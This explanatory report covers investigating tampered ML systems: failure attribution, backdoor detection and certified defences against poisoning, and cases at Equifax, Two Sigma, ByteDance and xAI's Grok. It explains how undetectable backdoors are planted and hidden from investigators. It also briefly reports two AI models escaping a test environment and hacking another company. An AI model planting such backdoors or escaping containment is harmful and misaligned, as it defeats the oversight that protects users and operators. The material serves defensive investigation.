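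Finding the step is harder than finding the agent. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), step accuracy was markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method tested. The paper reports the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When for its own method, which tracks how an error spreads from agent to agent, but that method became less accurate at identifying the agent on some of the longer transcripts.

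Some studies also count near misses. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a version of step accuracy that accepts any answer within a fixed distance of the right step. This is useful if a person will read the surrounding steps anyway, but it can make a method look better than it is. In a 20-step transcript with a tolerance of five steps, always guessing step 10 would be counted as correct for 11 of the 20 possible answers, or 55%.

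A bad decision may also have more than one source. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several perspectives on the same failure and grades the reasons a method gives. For example, one lending agent might misread a payslip and another might skip the check that would have caught the mistake. A rule that always picks the earliest error would identify only the first agent's error, although the lender could have prevented the loan refusal by fixing either one.

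### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Traceback normally begins with a bad output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that finding a backdoor earlier, by examining the model, is sometimes infeasible. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan model. The model is accurate, but the firm secretly sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank always approves the loan.

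A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. There are two main results, which depend on the investigator's access:

| | Investigator can only submit inputs | Investigator has the complete model |
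|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any | Certain simple networks built on random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices, or regular grids of points, are hard |
| What the trainer changes | Adds a hidden signature check | Chooses the "random" numbers used in training |

For the first result, the trainer adds a routine that treats part of each application as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's decision. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so no feasible amount of testing will find an input that triggers the routine. Seeing some doctored applications doesn't help anyone make new ones. But the construction isn't designed to hide the routine from someone who can read the model's code.

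The second result is more troubling for an investigator. These models combine an applicant's details with numbers drawn at random before training. A malicious trainer instead draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the key to an application then reverses the decision. The trainer otherwise follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and an investigator who has the parameters, the data and even those numbers can't detect the tampering.

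This proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose random features stay fixed, and doesn't cover large language models. It's an open question whether such a backdoor would survive the usual training of a deep network. The lattice assumption is also unproven, though modern cryptography relies on similar ones.

The theorem also does not apply to several kinds of evidence. For example, an investigator with a known clean copy can compare hashes and see that someone changed the file, however well the backdoor is hidden. This would help the lender if an insider had swapped the file, but not if the trainer had planted the backdoor before the lender approved the model.

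Custody evidence could also cover the training itself. The trainer would have to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm and that its random numbers were genuine. The bank could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. *PoTS* (2025) proposes proofs of individual training steps to detect backdoors in language models. Such checks work best when the outside firm provides only computing power, and are much harder to apply when the bank also relies on the firm to design the model.

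The bank could also retrain the model with its own random numbers. If the backdoor was only in the trainer's numbers, the new model won't have it. If one retrained model refused an application that the original approved, that would prove little, but if 50 all refused it, the bank would have good reason to examine the application. Training the suspect model a little further is no substitute, because the researchers show how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but ordinary further training doesn't change it.

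The second kind of backdoor also becomes easier to expose once somebody uses it. An investigator who had both the original and the doctored version of an application could subtract one from the other to get the key.

Backdoors planted through poisoned data are harder to hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, an investigator with the model can work out the trigger rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The attacker's training procedure taught the rule to a model from those examples, so the investigator can run the same procedure on a similar set. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

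Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy after 10,000 poisoned triggers, and the investigator's model with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, both models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

In practice, it is hard to get enough examples. With only 100 triggers, both sides reached just 51% to 62% accuracy, even with the simple rule. The lender might know of only a handful of loans that went to the fraud ring, and that would be far too few to work out a complicated rule.

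### Accusing the wrong person

Most traceback methods assume that a specific fault caused the bad decision. Gao and colleagues assume that users report bad suggestions honestly and that a backdoor caused them. Every run in Who&When is a failure labelled with the agent responsible, so it doesn't test whether a method can tell when no agent was at fault. If the lender used such a method on a refusal caused by ordinary drift, the method might still return a list of suspected faults.

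In Shan and colleagues' method, the investigator concludes that poisoning wasn't the cause if the first round can't clear either cluster. They tested the method on 500 ordinary mistakes and 2,000 wrong answers caused by specially altered inputs, and it attributed none of them to poisoned data. If those cases were independent and typical, the false alarm rate would probably be below 0.12%. But none of the altered inputs was designed to make an innocent data supplier look guilty.

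Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which an attacker designs a wrong answer so that traceback leads to an innocent supplier. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fabricated reports could also mislead CodeTracer. Both groups suggest having a person review the evidence.

Data can also help cause a bad decision even when the people who supplied it did nothing wrong. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor became reliable only when clean examples accompanied the poisoned ones. An investigator who removed the clean examples and saw the backdoor disappear might wrongly blame the people who supplied them.

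To trace a suspicious record to a person, the lender needs to know where the record came from and who changed it. Suppose a search of its past accounts matched CodeTracer's worst case, flagging 92 records of which 20 had been falsified. Treating all 92 customers as suspects would be wrong in 72 cases. If the change history showed that one employee's account had relabelled 20 of the records in a single evening, and that the other 72 had never changed, the lender could investigate that account next. It would still have to find out whether the employee or someone else had used the account to make the changes.

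## How far a compromise reached and how to limit it

Once the lender knows what changed and through whose account, it still has to work out how many applicants the edit affected. Security engineers call this the blast radius, meaning the set of decisions, people and systems that a compromise could have reached. For decisions, an investigator can start with a large set and narrow it twice:

| Set | Which decisions | At the lender |
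|---|---|---|
| Possibly exposed | All those since the last check that verified the system as clean | 8 weeks × 10,000 = 80,000 |
| Exposed | All those the altered version made | 6 weeks × 10,000 = 60,000 |
| Changed | All those the approved version would have made differently | 6 weeks × 700 = 4,200 |

The lender last verified its system at the start of week 18, two weeks before the edit. The 4,200 changed decisions consist of 3,000 refusals and 1,200 approvals, assuming all six weeks resembled the one the lender ran through both files.

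### Narrowing the estimate

To narrow the number of exposed decisions from 80,000 to 60,000, the lender needs to know when the altered file came into use. A hash of the file in each decision record would show this to the minute. If the records have no hashes but contain inputs and scores, the lender can rerun the inputs from weeks 18 and 19 through the approved file. If every score matches the stored one, the lender can exclude those 20,000 decisions. The file's modification date is weaker evidence, because whoever edited the file could also have reset the date. Without any of this evidence, the lender must assume that all 80,000 decisions were exposed.

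Even the 80,000 figure depends on what the week-18 check covered. If staff checked only the file on disk, they could have missed a swapped file running in memory. The lender would then have to go back to the last check that would have caught such a swap, or to the day the system went live if there was no such check.

The lender needs the original inputs and both files to narrow the 60,000 decisions to the 4,200 that changed. Without the inputs, it must treat all 60,000 as possibly changed.

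Stored scores would help. Suppose the two files show that the edit couldn't have moved anyone's score by more than 15 points. With a cut-off of 600, only applicants who scored from 585 to 614 could have got a different answer. But checking only that range would miss the applicant who scored 580 because the edit and a lost credit limit had each lowered their score by 15 points.

The figure of 4,200 covers only approvals and refusals. If the lender also uses the score to set interest rates, some of the 31,200 people both versions would have approved may be paying the wrong rate. The lender also has to find out which other systems loaded the file and what else the insider could have changed through the same account.

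### Limiting the damage in advance

Frequent integrity checks shrink all three sets. A weekly check would have caught the edit after about 10,000 decisions, 700 of them changed, and a daily check after about 1,430, 100 of them changed. But an insider who knows the schedule can put the approved file back just before each check, so the lender should check at unpredictable times or whenever the software makes a decision.

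In a staged release, a new version handles only a small share of cases at first. If the altered file had received 5% of applications during the six weeks, it would have made 3,000 decisions and changed 210 of them. If the lender picks the 5% at random, the other 95% also provide a fair comparison, because the marketing campaign affects both groups equally.

The smaller group makes a fault harder to see, though. With 500 applications a week going through the altered file, the 3-point gap in approval rates would be 1.3 standard errors after one week and 3.2 after six. The lender would learn much more by running the same 500 applications through both files, which would probably produce different decisions on about 35 of them in the first week. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends a similar comparison before release. None of this helps if an insider can edit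 the live file directly, so the scoring software also has to reject any file that hasn't gone through the release process.

Using a separate model for each region or product also limits the damage. If the lender had five regional scorecards with equal numbers of applicants, an edit to one would expose 12,000 decisions and change about 840. Investigators could compare that region with the other four, but this would be less reliable than comparing random groups because applicants differ between regions. The lender would also need enough past accounts to build five scorecards, and it would have five files to protect. Separation does little to limit the damage if one employee's account can edit all five.

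How far the damage from an agent can spread depends on its permissions. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne warns that a mistake can reach much further once an agent has access to data, tools, identities and external systems. Another engineer points out that an agent can take further actions based on its first mistake. For example, a lending agent that misreads a payslip might approve the loan, pay it out and raise the customer's credit limit.

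If the agent is only allowed to read applications and write recommendations, an investigator can quickly rule out the payment system, provided that the payment system itself enforces the limit. TechTarget reports that in 2026 two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. A list of permissions therefore shows only an agent's intended access, and investigators still need the other systems' logs to see what it reached.

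Making actions reversible reduces the harm from a wrong decision. The lender could, for instance, wait three days before paying out each loan, though a delay that short wouldn't have helped here because nobody noticed the edit for six weeks. Refusals can also be harder to reverse than they look, since the applicant may already have lost the house they wanted to buy. When the lender does reverse a decision, it should keep the original decision in the record, or investigators may later miss that the compromise changed it.

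Rollback means returning to an earlier version that the organisation has verified as good, even if a more recent one would be easier to restore. AWS recommends keeping past versions of both models and training data. If the lender restored an old scorecard but left poisoned accounts in its data, the next scorecard built from that data would have the same fault.

### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

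Quick containment can destroy evidence. For example, restarting the scoring server would erase the numbers in its memory, which may be the only proof that it was using a different file from the one on disk. But the lender processes roughly one application a minute, so each hour of delay exposes about 60 more applicants and changes about four more decisions.

It is easy to justify leaving the altered file in use for the few minutes it takes to copy it and the logs. Leaving it in use for another week in the hope of catching the insider would be hard to justify, because it would change about 700 more decisions.

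The lender can avoid most of the conflict by sending new applications to a clean server with the approved file, then disconnecting the old server without switching it off. This stops the harm while investigators copy the old server's memory. An agent may act again within seconds, so the lender should first revoke its credentials. This stops the agent from using outside systems but leaves its context and memory in place.

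Automatic recovery is a greater danger to evidence than a hasty engineer, because many systems restart or replace a faulty server before anyone has looked at it. The organisation has to set these systems up in advance to save a copy of the server first. The lender should also secure its logs before it suspends an employee's account, since the suspension would warn the employee.

### Limits built into training

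An organisation can also limit how many decisions a poisoned training record could affect. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by training many models and letting them vote:

1. A hash function assigns each training record to one of k groups, using only the content of that record.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. Each model votes on a new case, and the answer with the most votes wins.

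Adding or removing one record changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the decision is guaranteed to stay the same after up to

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

additions or removals, where t is 0 if a tie would go to the winner and 1 if it wouldn't. The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 to refuse an applicant. The guarantee covers 9 poisoned records, since (20 − 1)/2 = 9.5, or 10 if ties favour refusal. Ten changed votes would make it 25 to 25.

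Altering a record counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one group and the new one may join another. The 35-to-15 decision is therefore safe against only four altered records, or five if ties favour it. Levine and Feizi offer a stronger version for attackers who change only labels, like the fraud ring that relabelled defaulters. It ignores the label when assigning a record to a group, so each false label affects only one vote. Every model can also learn from all the records without their labels.

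The protection this gives depends heavily on the task. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer against more than 500 added or removed training images on a collection of handwritten digits, but only nine on a harder collection of small photographs. For the same share of test images, they could guarantee the answer against over 600 false labels on the digits and over 300 on the photographs.

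This protection reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. With protection against 600 false labels, the digit classifier was right just over 93% of the time, compared with about 99% for ordinary networks. If a lender split the FDIC's usual minimum sample of 1,000 good accounts and 1,000 bad ones among 50 models, each model would have only about 20 of each, far too few for a useful scorecard.

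The votes also help after an incident. Suppose the lender discovers that someone added eight false accounts to its training data. Those accounts can't have changed any decision with a guarantee of eight or more, so the lender can clear those decisions immediately. For the rest, it can remove the false accounts, retrain the models that received them (at most eight), and compare the new votes with the old ones. Chance differences between training runs don't affect this comparison, because Levine and Feizi fix the order of the records and the random seed for each model.

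Sharded training uses a similar division to reduce the retraining needed to remove data. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2019) split the data into shards and train a separate model on each. They also divide each shard into slices, add the slices one at a time, and save the model's parameters before adding each one. To remove a record from the eighth of ten slices, the developer restores the parameters saved before that slice and retrains only that model, adding the last three slices again without the record.

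The saving in retraining shrinks when the records to be removed are spread across many shards, as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out. If 50 false accounts landed at random in 50 shards, the lender would have to retrain about 32 models. Removing all the accounts it opened in weeks 20 to 25 would probably mean retraining all 50. If the lender gave each month's accounts their own shard, those six weeks would fall in only two or three shards, but each model would learn from only one month's borrowers.

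*A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that sharding doesn't reduce accuracy on simple tasks, but that developers need to combine it with other methods on complex ones. One such method is transfer learning, where each model starts from one already trained on other data. Transfer learning weakens the protection, because a fault in the shared starting model could reach every shard. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes later versions of sharding for networks of linked records, which would suit a lender looking for borrowers who share an address.

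Language models are harder to protect by voting because they write one token at a time and a change to one token can affect all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes stability, where poisoning can't change the output at all, from validity, where it can't produce a particular harmful output.

Suppose 50 models choose an agent's next step, and 30 vote to approve a loan, 15 to refer it to a person and 5 to refuse it. An attacker could change the result from "approve" to "refer" by changing 8 votes, but would need to change 13 to get "refuse". If a referral would do no harm, 13 is the more useful number.

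Ghitu and Wicker could give such guarantees for agents' tool calls even when an attacker had modified up to 0.5% of the training data. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that every answer requires running many models. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantees.

None of these methods would have stopped the week 20 edit, because an insider who can change the parameters of all 50 models, or the rule for counting their votes, doesn't need to poison any data.

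### Re-deciding past cases

After containing the compromise, the lender owes a remedy to the 3,000 people it refused because of the edit. It can re-decide each case by running the approved version on the original inputs. Using new inputs could be unfair, because someone who took a more expensive loan elsewhere after the refusal now has a debt that lowers their score. The lender still has to check what each person can afford today, so some will need compensation instead of a loan. The investment firm Two Sigma, for example, compensated clients after an employee altered its trading models.

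The 1,200 borrowers approved because of the edit have signed contracts, and most probably did not know that anything was wrong. The lender will usually have to keep these loans and prepare for more defaults.

How many people the lender has to tell depends on its evidence. If it can replay every application, it can write only to the 3,000 people the edit harmed. If it knows only when the altered file was in use, it has to write to all 27,600 people it refused in those six weeks. If it can't date the edit either, the number rises to 35,600, and only about one letter in 12 would go to someone the edit harmed. That many letters would worry many people needlessly, but without a letter, the 3,000 have no reason to think their refusals were wrong.

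The edit also distorted the lender's data. The lender should label the accounts from weeks 20 to 25 so that whoever builds the next scorecard knows how the lender chose those borrowers. If some of the 3,000 accept a late offer, their repayments will fill part of the gap in its records. The harm may have spread to other lenders, because any defaults among the 1,200 will appear in the credit bureau data those lenders use to build their own models.

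### Equifax's wrong credit scores

Equifax, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, had to identify the people affected by a 2022 mistake. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), the company changed the code on a scoring server on 17 March and put "test code" into live use. Some calculations, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, then used a fixed date instead of the current one. The wrong results went into the scoring models, and Equifax sold the resulting scores until 8 April. It accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

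Outsiders guessed at other causes. One AI executive told VentureBeat (2022) that the problem looked like errors in the data feeding a model, and another suggested data drift.

Equifax identified the affected people by what amounts to a baseline replay. It compared the scores it had issued with scores it simulated after correcting the code, according to the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), which would end a lawsuit over the error. The settlement covers everyone for whom this analysis found a difference in a score, or in one of the credit attributes behind it, that Equifax had reported to a third party. The law firm Orrick puts their number at about four million in *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026).

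Other published figures are much smaller because they count different things. Equifax (2022) said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more, while the Bureau counted only decreases:

| People counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference in a reported score or attribute | About 4 million | Orrick |
| Score lower by 10 points or more | Over 600,000 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
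| Score shifted by 25 points or more | Fewer than 300,000 | Equifax |
| Score lower by 25 points or more | 139,000 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |

Equifax said it had fixed the error on 6 April, but the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024) describes this as a partial fix that the company completed by 8 April. A lender that relied on the earlier date could have missed two days of affected applications.

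None of these figures shows how many people got a different lending decision. Equifax expected the number to be small. It could recalculate the scores, but only the lenders could rerun the decisions, because each had its own cut-offs and other criteria. The error affected lenders unevenly. Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Error* (2022), a notice from a company that buys mortgages from lenders, put the share of wrong scores at about 12%. A senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Warren cited a big bank where 18% of applicants had wrong scores, with an average swing of 8 points.

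Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022) did not require lenders to reassess a loan because of this error alone, even if the corrected score was below the required minimum, but they did have to use the corrected score when calculating Fannie Mae's price adjustments for the loan. The guidance covered mortgages that lenders had already made, not applicants they had refused.

Equifax notified lenders and insurers in the summer of 2022 and offered to reimburse them if they corrected their customers' rates. Dozens did so, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General. The senators complained that Equifax had failed to alert consumers. The company advised people who thought the error had affected a decision to contact their lender, but most would have had no way of knowing whether it had.

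The people affected may now get some money directly. A court gave preliminary approval to the $100 million settlement in August 2026. The final hearing is set for 22 January 2027, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026). Equifax denies wrongdoing. If all four million people claimed equal shares, each would get $25 before legal fees and other costs.

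## What organisations have been able to show in real incidents

Equifax's error was an accident, so the company could correct its code, recalculate the scores and count the differences. When an employee alters a system deliberately, the organisation also has to show who did it and why, and the employee may dispute the whole account. The investment firm Two Sigma, the Chinese technology company ByteDance and xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, have all reported unauthorised changes that seem to have come from inside. The questions in each case are what changed and when, which decisions the change affected, who made it and why, and whether anyone outside the company could check the answers.

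### Two Sigma's trading models

Two Sigma uses computer models to predict the prices of shares and other investments, and trades on the predictions. According to a January 2025 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the firm controlled changes to its models' code but kept some of the models' parameters in a database that many employees could rewrite. A modeller could therefore change how an approved model behaved without touching its code, much as someone did at the lender.

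Employees at Two Sigma began to warn about the database in March 2019, and the firm took four years to deal with the problem, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). After somebody accidentally overwrote parameters in May 2022, staff submitted tickets for changes, but the people who processed the tickets made the changes without reviewing them. Tickets like these help an investigator find out who asked for a change and when. They don't show that anyone approved it, and a dishonest modeller could submit one as easily as an honest modeller could. The lender could treat a missing change request as evidence of an attack, but that test would have revealed little at Two Sigma.

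The SEC later sued a modeller, Jian Wu. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 Wu secretly altered at least fourteen models he had created or helped to create. The changes allegedly made them copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while Wu told the firm that the forecasts were unique.

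Copying matters because an investment firm combines the forecasts of many models. Suppose a fund averages two forecasts, each typically wrong by σ. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the average is typically wrong by

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2).

If each model's forecast error has a standard deviation (σ) of 2 percentage points and the two models' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of their forecasts is typically wrong by 1.4 points. If one model is a copy of the other (ρ = 1), the average is typically wrong by 2 points, but the fund still assumes 1.4. It treats two "buy" forecasts as separate reasons to buy, and so buys too much. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma's trades differed from its intended strategies in amount, concentration and frequency.

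These correlations also exposed the changes, which the firm did not detect until it began monitoring. *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal* (Zuckerman and Chung, 2023) reports that executives learned of the changes that summer because some models agreed with each other more than expected. The Wall Street Journal article dated the changes to the past year, but the SEC's later dates cover 21 months. A search of only the shorter period would have missed many of the affected trades.

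Two Sigma told clients that the changes had made some funds $450 million and cost others $170 million. The SEC's figures are similar, at over $400 million in gains and about $165 million in losses, which the firm repaid. Two Sigma's figures give a net gain of $280 million, so someone who watched only total profits would have seen an improvement and had no reason to look for tampering.

Two Sigma measured the losses against how the funds "otherwise would have fared", in Zuckerman and Chung's words. They don't explain the calculation, but it evidently took some time, since the firm was still assessing the impact in its first letter to investors, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant Two Sigma suspends employee for misconduct causing client losses*. The obvious method is a baseline replay of each day's data, but the firm would then have to estimate which trades the approved models' forecasts would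 have led to, and at what prices.

Suppose a share costs $50.00 and the altered models buy a million of them, which pushes the average price paid up to $50.10. The approved models would have bought only 600,000, perhaps at an average of $50.06. If the share then rises to $51, the altered models have made $900,000 and the approved ones would have made $564,000, so the alteration gained the fund $336,000. An investigator who assumed a price of $50.10 in both cases would get $360,000 instead. Such errors can build up, because each day's trades depend on what the fund already holds. A client of Two Sigma therefore has to accept an estimate, unlike a refused loan applicant, to whom the lender can give a definite answer.

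Clients also couldn't check that estimate without the models, which investment firms keep secret. The SEC was better placed to check it, and specialists from its Quantitative Analytics Unit helped investigate Wu. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them.

Wu identified himself as the employee in December 2023 and denied responsibility for the losses. In a court filing described in Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*, he said that researchers regularly changed their models without asking, that no formal policy required approval, and that other staff decided whether to use his models and how much weight to give them. He blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls". Someone close to the situation told Zuckerman and Chung that Wu had adjusted only the models' calibration,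 which can be a more routine change. Aaron Brown, an experienced modeller with no knowledge of the case, told them that well-run firms require approval for changes to calibration as well as to the models themselves.

Wu's defence is mostly about authorisation. If nobody needed approval to change a parameter, it is hard to say which parameters count as the approved baseline. The SEC's findings support Wu's complaint about weak controls. But Two Sigma had approved the models when it released them, so the released versions are a reasonable baseline, and the lack of a policy wouldn't excuse misleading the firm about what the models did.

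In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu made further changes to hide the tampering after the firm discovered it. This is weaker evidence of intent than concealment from the start would have been. The office also alleges that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform once released, which would be much harder to explain innocently.

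Wu had a possible motive, since his pay rose from $2.8 million in 2021 to about $23 million in 2022. Checking who else benefited would have been less helpful, because Two Sigma's own executives and employees invest in some of the funds that gained, and many of them had nothing to do with the changes.

In September 2025 prosecutors charged Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and said he was a fugitive. They are also seeking his Manhattan apartment, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). A trial could test the allegations, but one is unlikely unless he returns.

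### ByteDance's training runs

The ByteDance case concerns model training rather than decisions about customers. In November 2024 the company told its staff that an intern, Keyu Tian, had attacked his team's training jobs in June and July by writing and altering code, because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. ByteDance had dismissed him in August. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, adds that Tian at first denied the attack, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading rumours about him. ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), its expenses and a public apology.

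Tian gave a different account on a podcast in October 2026. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that he admitted using a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days. He said this intern had been stopping other people's jobs and that he himself had never been short of computing power.

Former colleagues replied in a long document that the sabotage lasted from March 2024 to the end of July and affected two projects, first LlamaGen and then the larger Goku, which was developing a video generator. Accounts therefore differ on whether the attack lasted ten days, two months or nearly five months.

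Some of the alleged changes would have made the faults very hard to investigate. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) reports the colleagues' claims that they found code that made a model's errors grow rather than shrink during training, and code that doubled the size of each training step while the logs showed normal values. They also say Tian made the order of the training data depend on the current time, so the team couldn't replay a failed run exactly.

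Another alleged change made a machine occasionally skip its synchronisation with the others, which froze the whole job. Suppose this happened with a probability of 1 in 100,000 at each step. A run of 200,000 steps would freeze with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%,

but a test of 1,000 steps would reproduce the fault only about 1% of the time. The colleagues describe months of checking logs, rerunning jobs and trying different machines. When training recovered after a change, they couldn't tell whether they had fixed the problem.

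The team's version history didn't help either. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an earlier report by Tian's accusers, alleges that he altered PyTorch, a standard library for training models, inside Docker containers, which package a program with the software it needs. The team tracked its code with Git, which didn't record changes inside the containers. The report also alleges that Tian attended debugging meetings and adapted his attack to what his colleagues were checking. An organisation that suspects an insider should therefore limit who knows about its investigation.

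The colleagues say that on 30 July they found altered data-loading code on one machine by chance, and that its login records showed only its owner and Tian had used it. They say that the next day they found a large amount of suspected sabotage code in Tian's personal directory. This is fairly strong evidence of who made the changes, but a login identifies an account rather than a person, and the evidence comes from people in a bitter dispute with him. 凤凰网科技 found that two of the named witnesses were joint first authors on the Goku project, so they were probably in a position to know, but this doesn't confirm what they say about the files.

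They also make an allegation that amounts to model substitution. Tian was supposed to be developing an image generator, and they say the version he gave colleagues to try was really PixArt, a model anyone could download. They say his software secretly added the word "City" to every request, so anyone who typed the same request into both systems would get different pictures and might conclude that the models were different. To expose such a substitution, an investigator has to compare the models on the full input, including anything the software adds. Tian had not responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网科技 published its article.

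A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and an apology. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) cites a report by Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, that he also had to forfeit his wages. Tian accepts the award, but ByteDance's appeal was still under way in October 2026. A company can prove a breach of contract without proving how much damage it caused, so the ruling doesn't settle how long the sabotage lasted or which training runs it affected.

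ByteDance has been inconsistent about the damage. Mo and Goh (2024) report that the company called rumours of losses in the millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", and TechNode reports its claim that the attack didn't affect official projects. Companies have reason to play down losses in public and emphasise them in court, so outsiders would need the records of the training runs to judge either claim.

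A criminal court in Beijing punished another engineer more severely. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang, who worked in a department that used AI to make short dramas, was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison in the city's first criminal case over the sabotage of an AI model. Wang also had to pay the employer about 204,000 yuan for its losses. That is less than half of what Tian had to pay, so the size of the proven loss is a poor guide to how severely the law will treat a case.

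### Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025, the Grok bot that answers questions on the social network X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said in a short statement the next day that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to xAI, the change told the bot to give a particular response on a political topic and bypassed the company's normal review of prompt changes.

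This explains what changed and when, but xAI didn't name the person, give a motive or say how many replies the change affected. It promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests an employee was responsible.

Outsiders could verify more of this than they could at Two Sigma or ByteDance because the bot's replies were public and timestamped. Anyone could collect them and see roughly when the odd answers began. People could also have put the same questions to the Grok model outside X. Normal answers there would have made the bot's instructions a more likely cause than the model's weights. Some users asked Grok itself and got the answer that its creators had instructed it to discuss the topic. This turned out to be close to xAI's explanation, but a language model can make up such an answer.

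Nobody outside xAI could check whether the change was unauthorised, because the public replies would have looked the same if a manager had approved it. xAI didn't publish the review history or say which account made the edit.

xAI did begin to publish Grok's system prompts, so that the public could review later changes. This helps if the published prompt is the one that runs and contains all of the bot's instructions. In July 2025 the bot posted antisemitic and other extremist replies for about 16 hours, and xAI blamed an update to code elsewhere in the system that had added old instructions to the prompt. Someone who read only the published file could have missed them.

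xAI's account of the July fault also gave better evidence of its cause. xAI said it had experimented with removing instructions to find which lines produced the bad replies, and it published those lines. For the May incident, it gave neither the wording of the change nor the results of any such test.

### Comparing the cases

All three organisations had some controls on changes, but those controls did not prevent these changes. Two Sigma protected its code but left its parameters open to change. If the accusers are right, ByteDance's team tracked its own code but not the library underneath. xAI reviewed prompt changes, but someone could still make one without a review. In each case, a combined identifier like the lender's would have shown that something had changed, provided somebody compared it with an approved version.

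| | Two Sigma | ByteDance | Grok, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Parameters of at least 14 models | Training jobs and, according to colleagues, software, model weights and data order | The system prompt |
| When? | November 2021 to August 2023 | Ten days, two months or nearly five months in 2024 | From about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May |
| What did it affect? | Trades, with over $400 million in gains and about $165 million in losses | Research projects, with the extent in dispute | Public replies, with no count from xAI |
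| Who did it? | Jian Wu, who denies responsibility for the losses | Keyu Tian, who admits to about five incidents | xAI named nobody |
| Why? | Higher pay, according to prosecutors | Anger over resources, according to ByteDance; to stop another intern, according to Tian | xAI gave no reason |
| What exposed it? | Unexpected correlations between models | A chance discovery during debugging | Users noticed strange replies |
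| Who could check? | The SEC, but not clients | A court, for the evidence put before it | Anyone for the replies, only xAI for the authorisation |

Two Sigma came closest to showing which decisions had changed, probably because it had to repay clients and answer to a regulator. ByteDance and xAI have published less about their own incidents than Anthropic has about its accidental faults.

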